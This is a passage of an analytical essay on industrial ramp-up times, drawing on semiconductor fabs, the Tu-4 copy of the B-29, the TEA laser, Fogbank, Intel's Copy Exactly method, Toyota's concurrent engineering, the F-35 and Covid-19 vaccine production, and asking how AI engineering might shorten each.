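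Staggered starts also help. If a fab starts a new test lot every week, the first results still take 13 weeks, but after that a lot finishes every week. When the first lot finishes, 12 more are already on the line, started without its results. If the first lot shows that step 700 needs a longer clean, the team can make that change for every lot that hasn't reached step 700, but it's too late to fix step 100 on most of them.

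So engineers at a fab can learn dozens of separate lessons a year, but lessons that depend on one another take longer. When each fault shows up only in finished chips, and only after the previous one has been fixed, engineers can work through about four a year. Six such faults in a row would take 18 months. Better engineers could reduce this time by predicting the later faults, or by finding a measurement halfway through the process that reveals a fault early.

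They could also shorten each pass, because wafers spend much of the three months waiting for busy machines. If waiting took up half that time, a batch that went to the front of every queue would finish in about 45 days, which would allow eight passes a year instead of four. Fabs already do this with a few urgent batches, but they can't do it with every batch because each urgent one delays the others.

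TSMC's Arizona fab gives some idea of how much time existing knowledge saves. It went from its first engineering wafers to volume production in six to eight months, enough time to run wafers through the full process only two or three times in sequence. TSMC had already been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for about two years, and hundreds of American workers had spent months training there. Fortune reported that early yields in Arizona were higher than in Taiwan. Intel goes further in reusing existing knowledge and tries to copy every detail of a working fab.

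A new process takes longer, even when early tests go well. In July 2026 TSMC was already getting nearly 90 percent yield on a memory test chip made with A14, its next major process, but it planned to start trial production only in 2027 and volume production in 2028. TSMC needs part of that time to build capacity, and its customers need part of it to finish their designs.

The ramp-up can also continue after volume production begins. TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but it accounted for only 3 percent of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. In July 2026, more than a year and a half after volume production began at Arizona's fab 1, Chen described the fab as still ramping up.

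### Where the time goes

The next table sorts these delays by cause. The durations come from different fabs and overlap, so they don't add up to a total for any one project.

| Kind of time | Main examples | Rough size | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Permits, union agreements | 12 to 18 months for air permits on some large American projects | Faster decisions by officials, better-prepared applications |
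| Queueing | Waiting for machines to arrive, wafers waiting between steps | Perhaps half of each wafer's three months, and part of the year and a half before fab 2 got its machines | Earlier orders, more capacity at toolmakers |
| Physical | Construction, installing machines, processing wafers | Most of Exyte's 19 months for Taiwan | Night shifts, prefabricated sections, robots |
| Learning | Qualifying the line, raising the yield | Six to eight months to reach volume with a proven process, a year or more with a new one | Better experiments, knowledge from other fabs |

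By Exyte's figures, an American fab built as fast as a Taiwanese one would start production 19 months sooner. TSMC's engineers already know how to build at that speed, so most of the time saved would have to come from officials, crews and contractors. Superhuman engineering would matter more once the fab is built, especially for a new process, where it could remove several three-month passes from the ramp-up.

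## Copying a proven process: the Tu-4, the TEA laser, Fogbank and Intel

TSMC could start its Arizona fab quickly because it was already making the same chips in Taiwan. But an organization can struggle to resume making something it has made before. In 2000 the US government decided to resume production of Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s, and it didn't succeed until 2008.

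Rapid industrial growth would be mostly copying, as companies built a tenth and a hundredth robot factory from the design of the first. How fast they could build them depends on why copying sometimes takes years.

### Knowledge that never reaches the manual

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in production but have not written down, and may not be able to write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher and argued that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was that a cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

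The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) argued that all knowledge rests partly on unwritten rules, some of which may be impossible to write down even in principle. He later examined a case in which Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after being struck. Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

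The term covers several problems that need different remedies. Some know-how is missing from the manual only because nobody thought to record it. For example, a technician might wipe a nozzle before each run and could explain the habit if asked. Other know-how is in the materials and machines. A supplier's rubber might always contain a trace of a metal that helps glue stick, without anyone at the factory knowing. And some skills, such as feeling that a weld is about to go wrong, are hard to describe even for the people who have them.

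### An aircraft without its factories

The Soviet Union copied the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War, without access to Boeing's drawings. It worked from three B-29s that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after missions against Japan. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one apart to measure every piece and kept the others for flying and reference.

The Soviet government ordered the copy in June 1945, and the first Tu-4 flew 23 months later, in May 1947. Boeing had taken about two years from the prototype order to the B-29's first flight, so by that measure having a finished aircraft to copy didn't make the Soviet programme much faster. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, because the first Tu-4s came from the factory that would mass-produce them, while Boeing's first aircraft were prototypes. Still, the Tu-4 didn't enter service until 1949.

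One difficulty was that American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills rolled it to metric sizes. A sixteenth of an inch is 1.5875 millimetres. Using 1.5-millimetre sheet instead would make a panel 5.5 percent thinner. A flat panel's buckling load varies with the cube of its thickness, so this load would fall by about 16 percent. Sheet 2 millimetres thick would be strong enough but 26 percent heavier. Tupolev's engineers had to make such choices throughout the aircraft, recalculating the strength of the parts as they went, and they kept the empty weight within about 1 percent of the original.

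The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, used Soviet engines and cannon, which the country already knew how to make. Much of the rest, from the electronics to the tyres, required materials and components that Soviet industry had never produced. Engineers could examine a B-29's tyres but couldn't learn from them how to mix and cure the rubber, so suppliers across the country had to develop their own processes. Most of the knowledge the Soviet Union lacked was in Boeing's supply chain and couldn't be recovered by measuring the aircraft.

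### The laser that nobody built from the papers

Collins studied a much simpler object, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. This is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. An electric current has to pass evenly through the gas, but at that pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. The laser prevents this with pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory built the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970.

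In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories that the know-how had come from. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports.

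Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that had already built a working laser. They visited it, telephoned it or exchanged staff with it, and often went back with more questions after their first attempt failed. Of the twelve transfers that Collins traced, four involved somebody working at another laboratory for a longer period. Two scientists tried to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built a working laser, and both attempts failed.

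One of the missing details was the position of a capacitor, the component that stores the charge for each pulse. Collins explained in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, that anyone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold this heavy part close to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram, which didn't specify the wire's length, would naturally put the capacitor on the bench and run a longer wire to the electrode. A longer wire has more inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current more strongly. The length of the pulse rises roughly with the square root of the inductance, so quadrupling the inductance roughly doubles the pulse's length, which gives an arc time to form.

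Even the laboratories that had working lasers didn't fully understand them. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. A British laboratory tried and failed to meet that standard, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had already built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

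Not all of this knowledge was tacit. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists told Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer anything. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles prove that their writers have done something without letting anyone else do it. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its writers to check the tolerances. The TEA laser was also new and unreliable, and one scientist said that big ones might work one day in five. Engineers who copy a mature process have much better instructions and a more reliable original.

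### Fogbank and the missing impurity

The US government had made Fogbank successfully for years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, needed more of the material to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. By 2000 the NNSA had few records of the process, and almost all of the experienced staff had left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The old production buildings were gone too, except for a small pilot plant.

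NNSA recognized the risk from the start. It planned to open a new facility in March 2005, leaving more than two years to relearn the process before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. In the meantime it would practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute material. But it stopped work there in 2003 to pay for other programmes, resumed it in 2004, and did less than it had planned. It also put off the search for a substitute, partly because computer models in 2000 couldn't show that another material would work as well, and partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

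The new facility opened about a year late. Its schedule had no room for delays, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied. In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it was idle.

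The batches were bad because the new process made Fogbank purer than the old one had, according to a 2009 article in a journal of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*, which quotes the article, reports that an impurity in the original material turned out to be essential. The original makers had never controlled it deliberately because they didn't know it mattered. NNSA had to change the new process to put the impurity back.

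NNSA rejects the popular claim that it forgot how to make Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which the agency insisted that it had never lost the knowledge, but admitted that retirements had made production harder to rebuild. The two accounts can be reconciled, because NNSA had enough historical records to reconstruct the steps, but nobody could have recorded the importance of something that had gone unnoticed.

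Gaps in tacit knowledge didn't cause the whole delay either. NNSA had estimated that perfecting the process in the new facility would take two years. The facility opened around spring 2006 and was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, so relearning took about as long as expected. GAO points out that the facility opened a year late, which matches the warhead's delay almost exactly. Better knowledge of the old process could have shortened the two years of learning, but it wouldn't have settled the argument about safety rules.

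### Intel copies what it doesn't understand

Intel uses a method called Copy Exactly to move a new process from the factory where engineers developed it to the factories that will use it for mass production. Engineers copy everything that might affect the process, even if they can't explain how, because the results may depend on something nobody has noticed. They make exceptions only when copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. In a talk published by STVP as *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader said that the factories have the same equipment and recipes, and even the same paint and floor tiles.

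Intel had reason to be so strict. In the 1980s, engineers who moved a process to a new factory usually tried to improve it with newer machines or different settings. This worked while processes were simple. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) concluded from Intel's 1-micron process that uncontrolled engineering changes could limit a factory's output. At the next generation, 0.8 microns, a reliability fault delayed one new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match those of the original line.

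By then chips had become sensitive to conditions engineers used to ignore, such as air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water. In one case the length of an electrode's cooling hose had ruined the process. The problem was similar to the one with the TEA laser's wire, but such a cause is far harder to find in a factory with hundreds of steps.

Intel checks the copy at four levels, and engineers have to match each level before they go on to the next.

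| Level | What Intel compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What goes into each machine and how it is installed | Gas flow, temperature, pipe diameter, number of bends in a pipe |
| Single step | The result of one step on the wafer | Film thickness, electrical resistance |
| Group of steps | Test structures that several steps produce together | Small capacitors, long winding metal lines |
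| Product | The finished chip | Electrical performance |

If a result doesn't match, engineers have to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else. For example, if low gas pressure makes a film too thin, running the machine for longer would restore the thickness. But the film might be less dense, and nobody would know until chips started to fail.

Copying also makes faults easier to trace. If two factories differ in 40 ways, and a fault could come from any one difference or any pair of them, engineers have 820 possible explanations to consider, compared with three if the factories differ in only two ways. Intel once traced a very subtle fault in a new factory's metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe. The search took only a week because the factory differed from the original in so few ways that engineers had just two possible causes to test.

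Intel introduced the method with its 0.5-micron process in the 1990s, and two new factories matched the original line's yield. By the 0.25-micron generation, new factories routinely matched the original line's yield from their first test wafers. Gasser also reports higher output across these generations. The evidence comes from Intel's own engineers, and because it compares one generation with the next, other improvements may explain part of the gain. But the drop in catch-up time, from a year to almost none, is large.

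The factories stay alike afterwards because when engineers at one site find an improvement, all the sites normally adopt it within a week or on an agreed schedule. According to STVP, some engineers hate this because they want to adjust the settings at their own plant. The method only works if a good original exists, and Intel doesn't use it while developing a process, when engineers need the freedom to try things.

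Intel still had to teach people when it copied equipment. *Process knowledge transfer* (Sanchez, Renowden and colleagues, 1989) reports that from 1983 Intel recorded training programmes for workers who were about to take over a process, and that these became its main way of passing knowledge from development to manufacturing.

### Would AI face the same barrier?

The argument for this is that an AI system that has learned from books, papers and manuals is in the same position as the British laboratories that had only the published articles. If the important facts were never written down, greater intelligence can't extract them. Collins later added a deeper objection. According to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book, Collins holds that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society and not to individuals. People pick it up by taking part in that society, which he thinks machines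 cannot do.

That objection matters less for factories than it might for diplomacy, because the obstacles to making TEA lasers work were physical, such as the inductance of a wire. Visitors to working laboratories learned how short the wire had to be by looking. A superhuman engineer with the circuit diagram could calculate the length, and would have good reason to do so, knowing that the pulse had to be fast. Similarly, the rule that is useless to Polanyi's human cyclist is what a programmer needs to balance a robot bicycle.

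Sensors could also record what workers never write down. Cameras on the original TEA laser would have shown where the capacitor was. In a factory, cameras could capture the technician wiping the nozzle, and sensors in the tools could measure how hard workers press or turn them. An AI could then learn a skill from thousands of examples without anyone having to describe it. If people still do the physical work, the AI has to teach the next group of workers through advice and practice, which takes longer than copying a file. With full automation, it could copy the skill directly to another robot of the same type.

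Fogbank is a harder case. Chemical measurements of every batch might have revealed the impurity, which cameras would have missed, and comparing old batches with new ones would then have identified it as one difference. But the old records alone couldn't have shown that it mattered, because even a thousand good batches with about the same amount of an impurity don't show what happens without it. Somebody would still have had to make and test batches with different amounts. An AI could have suggested that experiment early, ideally in the pilot plant between 2000 and 2005, and might have saved much of the year that NNSA spent on the problem after March 2007.

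It would have been safer to treat every difference as dangerous until somebody proved it harmless, as Intel does. That requires a detailed record of the original, which is best made while the original plant is still running. By 2000 the process had been stopped for years, so no AI could have measured it then.

Los Alamos now uses AI to recover what its earlier staff did write down. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a tool that makes the laboratory's classified documents searchable. Language models summarize old papers and pick out keywords, and a chatbot answers questions with passages from the documents. It covers more than two million documents, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), and Terrier's manager estimates that people would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's eight decades of papers.

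Such a tool would be most useful where the records are good. Workers at Rocky Flats, a closed plant in Colorado that made the cores of nuclear weapons, documented every process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory already uses those records to make decisions about new production. Terrier would have helped less with Fogbank, because there were few records to search. The laboratory hasn't published figures on how much time the tool saves. The same magazine also stresses mentoring as a way to pass on lessons that aren't in any manual or database.

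The other reply is that an AI which has learned to run one plant can be copied to the next. AIs also don't retire, so NNSA wouldn't have lost its experienced staff if they had been AIs. With the TEA laser, an experienced builder needed days for a task that took some newcomers months. Copying an AI with that experience could give every laboratory an experienced builder at once, which might save much of that time. But the AI's owner would have to agree, and companies that now keep their methods secret would have the same reasons to keep such an AI to themselves.

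A copy also lacks any knowledge the original lacked. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s didn't know about the impurity, so perfect copies of them wouldn't have known either. The copies might have avoided the problem by repeating the old cleaning steps out of habit. But the new facility couldn't be identical to the old one because it had to meet modern safety rules. An AI would have had little basis for predicting which changes were safe if it had seen only one plant, and a much better one if it had run twenty slightly different plants.

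Intel's method and copied AI would therefore work well together. If ten matching factories each try a different change, the AI in all ten can learn from every result. A superhuman engineer would see possible improvements everywhere, and the main danger is that each copy would make its own, so that the factories would soon stop being comparable. The AI's owners would need to impose the same discipline on the copies that Intel imposes on its engineers, who find it annoying.

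An AI could have redone the strength calculations for metric sheet metal in hours and suggested how to make the tyres. But the Soviet Union would still have lacked Boeing's suppliers and needed the equipment to make the tyres.

In the earlier example of a 42-month project, a copied factory would take half the time if it needed only one learning cycle to confirm that it matched the original. Intel's record suggests that human engineers can already achieve most of that reduction when they have a running plant to copy and permission to study it. AI would add more when the plant and its staff are gone, as at Fogbank, or when the new factory can't be an exact copy.

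## Toyota and the F-35: preparing production before the design is finished

Intel can copy a factory only after somebody has built a good one. A company with a new product has nothing to copy, but it can save time by preparing production while its engineers are still designing it. Manufacturers call this concurrent engineering. For example, a carmaker might order the dies for a door before it has finished testing prototypes, and risk having to recut them if the design changes.

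Toyota overlapped design and production work and became one of the fastest carmakers at developing new models. The US military overlapped the two far more on the F-35 fighter. It bought hundreds of the aircraft while still testing them, then had to pay to rework many it had already accepted.

### When an early start pays

Suppose a company takes 12 months to design a product and 10 months to make the tooling. If it waits for the finished design, the tools are ready after 22 months. If it starts on the tooling after 6 months, the tools could be ready after 16. But if there is a 40 percent chance that a late design change will add 5 months of rework, the expected time is 16 + 0.4 × 5, or 18 months. If engineers predicted problems better and cut that chance to 10 percent, the expected time would fall to 16.5 months.

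Starting early saves time on average if the chance of a late change, multiplied by the delay it would cause, is less than the time saved. Here the early start saves 6 months, which is more than the delay a late change would cause, so it would be worthwhile even if the change were certain. But a company that starts even earlier has to guess more of the design, and a wrong guess ruins more finished work. The table adds invented figures for starting in month 3.

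| Tooling starts after | Months if nothing changes | Chance of a late change | Months it would add | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 22 | none | – | 22 |
| 6 months | 16 | 40% | 5 | 18 |
| 6 months, better prediction | 16 | 10% | 5 | 16.5 |
| 3 months | 13 | 80% | 9 | 20.2 |
| 3 months, better prediction | 13 | 20% | 9 | 14.8 |

Starting after 3 months is worse than starting after 6 with ordinary engineers, but it becomes the fastest plan with better prediction. Better engineers could therefore save more than the month and a half they save on the original schedule, because they could also gain time by starting sooner.

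Expected time leaves out the cost of scrapped tools, but delay can be expensive too. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) estimated that each day of delay in launching a very successful car could cost the carmaker nearly $1 million in profit. With losses that large, scrapping some dies can be worth the money if it means launching sooner.

Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney warned in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997) against overlapping as much as possible, because careless overlap can raise costs and make the product worse. Overlap works best when early information is close to final and late changes are cheap. If a measurement settles early but would be expensive to change, designers can freeze it so that toolmakers can start. Toolmakers can also start from a rough value and correct it later when a measurement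 settles late but is cheap to change.

When a design is both unsettled and expensive to change, splitting it into parts sometimes helps. In *Development period and Its Reduction*, Fujimoto gives the example of separating a car's upper body from its underbody, so that engineers can start detailed work on the underbody without waiting for the upper body.

### What overlap did for carmakers

Clark, Chew and Fujimoto compared 29 projects at 20 carmakers, for models that went on sale between 1980 and 1987. Japanese projects took about 43 months from the first concept work to launch, while American and European ones took about 62. The overlap ratio in the next table is a rough measure of how much the engineering stages overlap. The figures on quality after launch come from only 12 companies.

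| | Japan | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average months from concept to launch | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Overlap ratio | 1.63 | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Start of die cutting | before the last prototype is complete | after it is complete | after it is complete |
| Design changes as a share of body-die costs | 10–20% | 30–50% | 10–30% |
| Projects launched late | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Months to reach normal quality once production starts | 1.4 | 11 | 12 |

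Part of the 20-month gap arose because the Japanese cars were simpler and suppliers did more of the engineering. After adjusting for these differences, Clark and colleagues still found a Japanese lead of 12.5 months. Clark and Fujimoto's *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (1989) also put the real advantage at about 12 months.

Although Japanese carmakers started cutting dies earlier than American ones, they spent a smaller share of their die costs on changes. Their factories also reached normal quality much sooner, so the ramp-up doesn't seem to have used up the time they saved in development.

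Clark and colleagues thought communication explained this. American body engineers tended to hand over their work in one large batch, so a die maker who started early had to guess the design. Japanese engineers usually released three versions of a drawing, two of them preliminary, and talked informally with the die makers in between. The die makers could also ask for changes while these were still cheap. For example, a body engineer may not consider that a rounded corner is easier to mould precisely than a square one but harder to machine.

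Among the Japanese projects, those with more overlap tended to finish sooner, with a correlation of -0.64. Among the American and European projects, overlap and finishing time were almost unrelated. This fits the idea that overlap helps only when the two groups talk, but there were only 12 Japanese projects, and the companies chose which projects to submit. Clark and colleagues couldn't measure communication well enough to include it in their statistical analysis, and they called these conclusions tentative.

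### Toyota keeps several designs open

Toyota also reduces the risk of late changes by waiting longer to choose a design. In the usual approach, engineers pick the most promising design early, test it and modify it until it works. In set-based design, they develop several alternatives at once and drop the weaker ones as evidence comes in. *The Second Toyota Paradox* (Ward, Liker and colleagues, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995) describes Toyota's version. The paradox is that Toyota delayed decisions and had its suppliers build far more prototypes, sometimes to a seemingly absurd degree, yet it developed cars quickly.

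*Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering* (Sobek, Ward and Liker, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1999) describes a supplier that typically offered Toyota five to seven ideas for a new car's air conditioning. Three or four were left by the time Toyota's management approved the car's styling. The supplier built and tested all of those, and Toyota cut the list to two and then to one. The same supplier also worked for an American carmaker, whose engineers picked the idea that looked most promising almost at once and then kept ordering changes, some of them late and costly.

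An exhaust supplier made 10 to 20 different systems, and once 50, for the first prototype of a Toyota car, while suppliers to Nissan and Chrysler made one. The supplier tested Toyota's exhausts on a borrowed engine and plotted how much each design quietened the engine against how much it obstructed the flow of gas. If Toyota later decided that the car had to be quieter, its engineers could use these plots to choose another exhaust without starting again.

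Toyota can start preparing a factory while several designs are still open, because each group promises to stay within the range of designs it has announced. Other groups can then begin work on whatever those designs have in common. If all three remaining versions of a door need the same size of press, the factory can order the press before anyone has chosen among them.

Toyota also decides on different parts at different times. It usually chooses the transmission very early, because transmissions are expensive and take a long time to make. It can leave the exhaust undecided until it builds its first complete prototype, because exhausts are simple and cheap. This follows the same rule as Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney's model, although Toyota's engineers seem to have learned it from experience.

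Toyota handles body dies similarly. Its die makers treat the dimensions in the drawings as targets. They make the dies, stamp a set of parts, rivet them together into a trial body and look for uneven gaps. Then they change whichever dies are cheapest to change and update the drawings to match. American manufacturers usually required each part to meet its own specification first, and often had to change the dies again when the parts didn't fit together. According to Dr. Dobb's, Japanese die makers also left extra metal where they expected changes, because it is easier to cut metal away than to add it back.

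The evidence for set-based design is weaker than the evidence for overlap. It comes mostly from interviews, and nobody has measured how much time the method saves by itself. Sobek and colleagues report that Toyota designed car bodies several months faster than Chrysler, but companies measure development time from different starting points. Toyota's engineers also had unusually deep technical knowledge and very capable suppliers. Because other Japanese carmakers didn't use the method, it can't explain why Japanese companies in general were faster.

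Machine Design's *How to Develop Products like Toyota* suggests one reason some attempts at concurrent engineering failed. Kennedy, quoted in the article, says companies planned production in detail while the design was still unstable, then had to throw away expensive tooling. Kennedy recommends that designers and manufacturing engineers agree on the main trade-offs before overlapping their detailed work.

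### The F-35: building aircraft before the tests are finished

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin makes for the American armed forces and their allies. The Pentagon began ordering production aircraft in 2007, less than a year after the first test aircraft flew. It didn't finish the main series of development flights until 2018, and by then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 250 aircraft.

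This overlap is riskier than Toyota's. A carmaker that guesses wrong has to alter a set of dies, but the Pentagon had to alter both the tooling and every affected aircraft it had already bought. If a fault costs $1 million per aircraft to repair, the total is $20 million if it is found after 20 aircraft and $250 million if it is found after 250.

In 2010, for example, engineers were bending and loading an F-35B, the version that can land vertically, to simulate years of flying. They found cracks in a main bulkhead after about 1,500 simulated flight hours, although the aircraft was supposed to last 8,000. Lockheed Martin had to redesign the part for new aircraft and strengthen it in those it had already built.

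GAO reported in 2012 that the first four yearly production contracts had run more than $1 billion over budget and that aircraft were arriving more than a year late on average. Design changes accounted for only part of this. In 2013 GAO put the cost of reworking aircraft from the first ten years of production at $1.7 billion. The Pentagon was planning to spend about $58 billion on 289 aircraft before flight testing ended, so the rework came to roughly 3 percent of the purchase price.

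That share is small enough that the gamble might have been worthwhile if it had produced useful fighters years earlier. But the early aircraft lacked much of the planned combat software, and the Marine Corps didn't declare its first squadron ready for combat until 2015, eight years after the first production order. A government can limit this risk by building the factory and tooling early but ordering few aircraft until the tests are done. In 2020, vaccine makers also gambled by making doses before the trials had finished, but they could discard the doses if a vaccine failed.

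The Pentagon's planners expected computer models to find many of the F-35's faults before it flew, but GAO warned that they were relying on models they had not yet checked against enough real flights. Buyers could easily make a similar mistake with AI. A superhuman engineer's predictions might be much better than those of the F-35's designers, but a buyer would still need to know how much better before ordering hundreds of aircraft.

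The F-35 programme later ran into the same problem with an upgrade. In 2023 Lockheed Martin began building aircraft with new computers whose software wasn't ready. The Pentagon refused to accept them for about a year, and finished fighters piled up at the factory, so faster assembly wouldn't have helped. In 2025 GAO reported that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

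### What AI could change

AI could reduce late changes partly by doing what Japanese carmakers did in the 1980s. If AI systems designed both the car body and the dies, the body designer could share every preliminary change immediately and find out within minutes how it would affect the dies, without waiting for a formal release or a weekly meeting. This would be harder between companies, because suppliers may not want to show a customer's AI how they work or what their parts cost.

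Better simulation would catch other changes. For example, a steel sheet bent in a press springs back slightly when the press opens, so toolmakers shape the die to bend it a little too far. If they misjudge the amount, they have to recut the die and try again. An AI with records from thousands of earlier dies could probably predict the right shape more often. It would have more trouble with a new alloy, and might do better to press a few small samples before ordering the full-sized die.

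An AI could easily design a thousand alternative exhausts instead of 20, but someone would still have to build and test physical prototypes, and the company would learn very little from most of the thousand.

Superhuman engineers might need fewer alternatives than Toyota does. Sobek and colleagues accept that refining a single design can work well when each round is fast, changes are cheap and the first guess is good. Their example is Microsoft, whose programmers combined and tested their code weekly or even daily. An AI could work this way on parts it can simulate accurately and keep several options open for the rest.

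In the earlier example, better prediction cuts the expected time from 18 months to 16.5, and making the tools accounts for 10 of those months. That work is mostly physical. A foundry casts the block for a large die, machines cut it to shape, workers polish and fit it, and a press stamps trial parts. An AI could write the cutting instructions immediately, find a shop with a free machine, divide the dies among several shops and reduce the number of trial rounds. But it couldn't make a given machine cut hard steel much faster without changing the tool or the material.

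If tool-making took 4 months instead of 10, the company could wait for the finished design and still have its tools in 16 months. That is slightly faster than starting 10-month tooling after 6 months with better prediction. Starting the 10-month tooling after 3 months would still be about a month faster on average, but waiting avoids the risk of scrapping tools because of a late change. Faster tooling therefore makes it less important to predict the design correctly. It also shortens the delay caused by a mistake, since the shop can replace a die sooner.

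Human engineers have already made car development much faster. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* lists manufacturing skill in prototyping and die making among the reasons for the Japanese lead in the 1980s. According to Wasserman in *Accelerated Testing*, carmakers then often took more than 48 months to develop a car, but within about ten years some took less than 24.

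Computer-aided design helped, but software alone doesn't seem to have been enough. Clark and colleagues found that engineers at all the carmakers used it heavily, and saw no sign that the Japanese used it more. Fujimoto points out that Japanese companies adopted it late and still led in shortening development, because they were better organized to find and solve problems early. A company that bought superhuman engineering but kept its old approval meetings might also save less time than it expected.

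The quickest way to get tooling is to use what the factory already has. Denso, Toyota's main radiator supplier, studied what all its customers were likely to need and designed a family of radiator cores that a single line could make, switching between them in minutes. Each car then needed different tanks and tubes, but no new core or production line. Clark and colleagues similarly estimated that in car projects of the 1980s, raising the share of parts that a carmaker designed specially and in-house from 40 to 60 percent added six to eight months to a project.

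An AI could search far more thoroughly than people do for designs that work with existing tools. A humanoid robot might use motors, bearings and castings that factories already make for cars, even if custom parts would be lighter. This would probably save more time than finding ways to make tooling for custom parts more quickly, as long as the existing factories had spare capacity.

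## Covid-19 vaccines: building production before the product was proven

In 2020 several drug companies began mass-producing Covid-19 vaccines before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American company Pfizer and its smaller German partner BioNTech went from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorized vaccine in just under eleven months, and had made about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021. Their record gives some idea of how far money, urgency and parallel work can shorten the path to mass production without superhuman engineering.

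### From a genetic sequence to 3 billion doses

The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. After an injection, the body's cells follow the instructions and make a harmless piece of the coronavirus, which prepares the immune system for the virus itself.

At a Pfizer plant in Missouri, bacteria multiply loops of DNA that contain the gene for this protein. Workers in Massachusetts use the DNA as a template to make the mRNA. A third plant, in Michigan, encloses the mRNA in tiny particles of fatty molecules called lipids and fills the vials. For Europe, BioNTech made the mRNA in Mainz, and a Pfizer plant in Belgium did the rest.

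Most of the dates in the table come from *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021), and the figure for February 2021 comes from *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early January 2020 | China shares the virus's genetic sequence |
| 17 March 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their partnership |
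| May 2020 | Pfizer says it will spend $150 million to make room in four of its plants |
| July 2020 | The US government orders 100 million doses, and the main trial begins |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorizes the vaccine |
| 11 December 2020 | The United States authorizes it |
| End of February 2021 | Pfizer's American plants have supplied 48 million doses |
| During 2021 | Total output passes 1 billion doses |
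| End of 2021 | Total output reaches about 3 billion doses |

Pfizer's *Vaccine Production* (2020) put the usual time for a new vaccine at 10 to 15 years. The previous record was four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s, according to Breakthroughs' *Shot of a Lifetime*. Both figures include research and clinical trials, so they don't show that companies had learned to build factories ten times faster.

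Pfizer and BioNTech built very little from the ground up. Pfizer used plants it already owned and made room in them by paying contractors to produce some of its other medicines. BioNTech bought an existing plant in Marburg, Germany, and had it running by February 2021. In May 2021, BioNTech announced that it would build a factory from scratch in Singapore, but it didn't expect to open it until 2023.

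Converting a plant could be slow too. In March 2021 the American company Merck agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's rival vaccine. Bown reports that Merck took seven months to start filling vials in Pennsylvania, and that its North Carolina plant, which it was converting to make the vaccine itself, produced nothing that year.

### What ran in parallel

Vaccine makers usually wait for the results of phase 3, the last and largest trial, before they pay for production capacity, because most vaccines fail their trials. The first phase 3 results for Covid-19 vaccines came in November 2020. Pfizer's early batches took 110 days, so a batch that was ready when the United States authorized the vaccine must have been started by about 23 August. If Pfizer had waited for the results, its first batch would have been ready in late February or March, even with a finished factory, and later still if it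 had also waited to prepare its plants.

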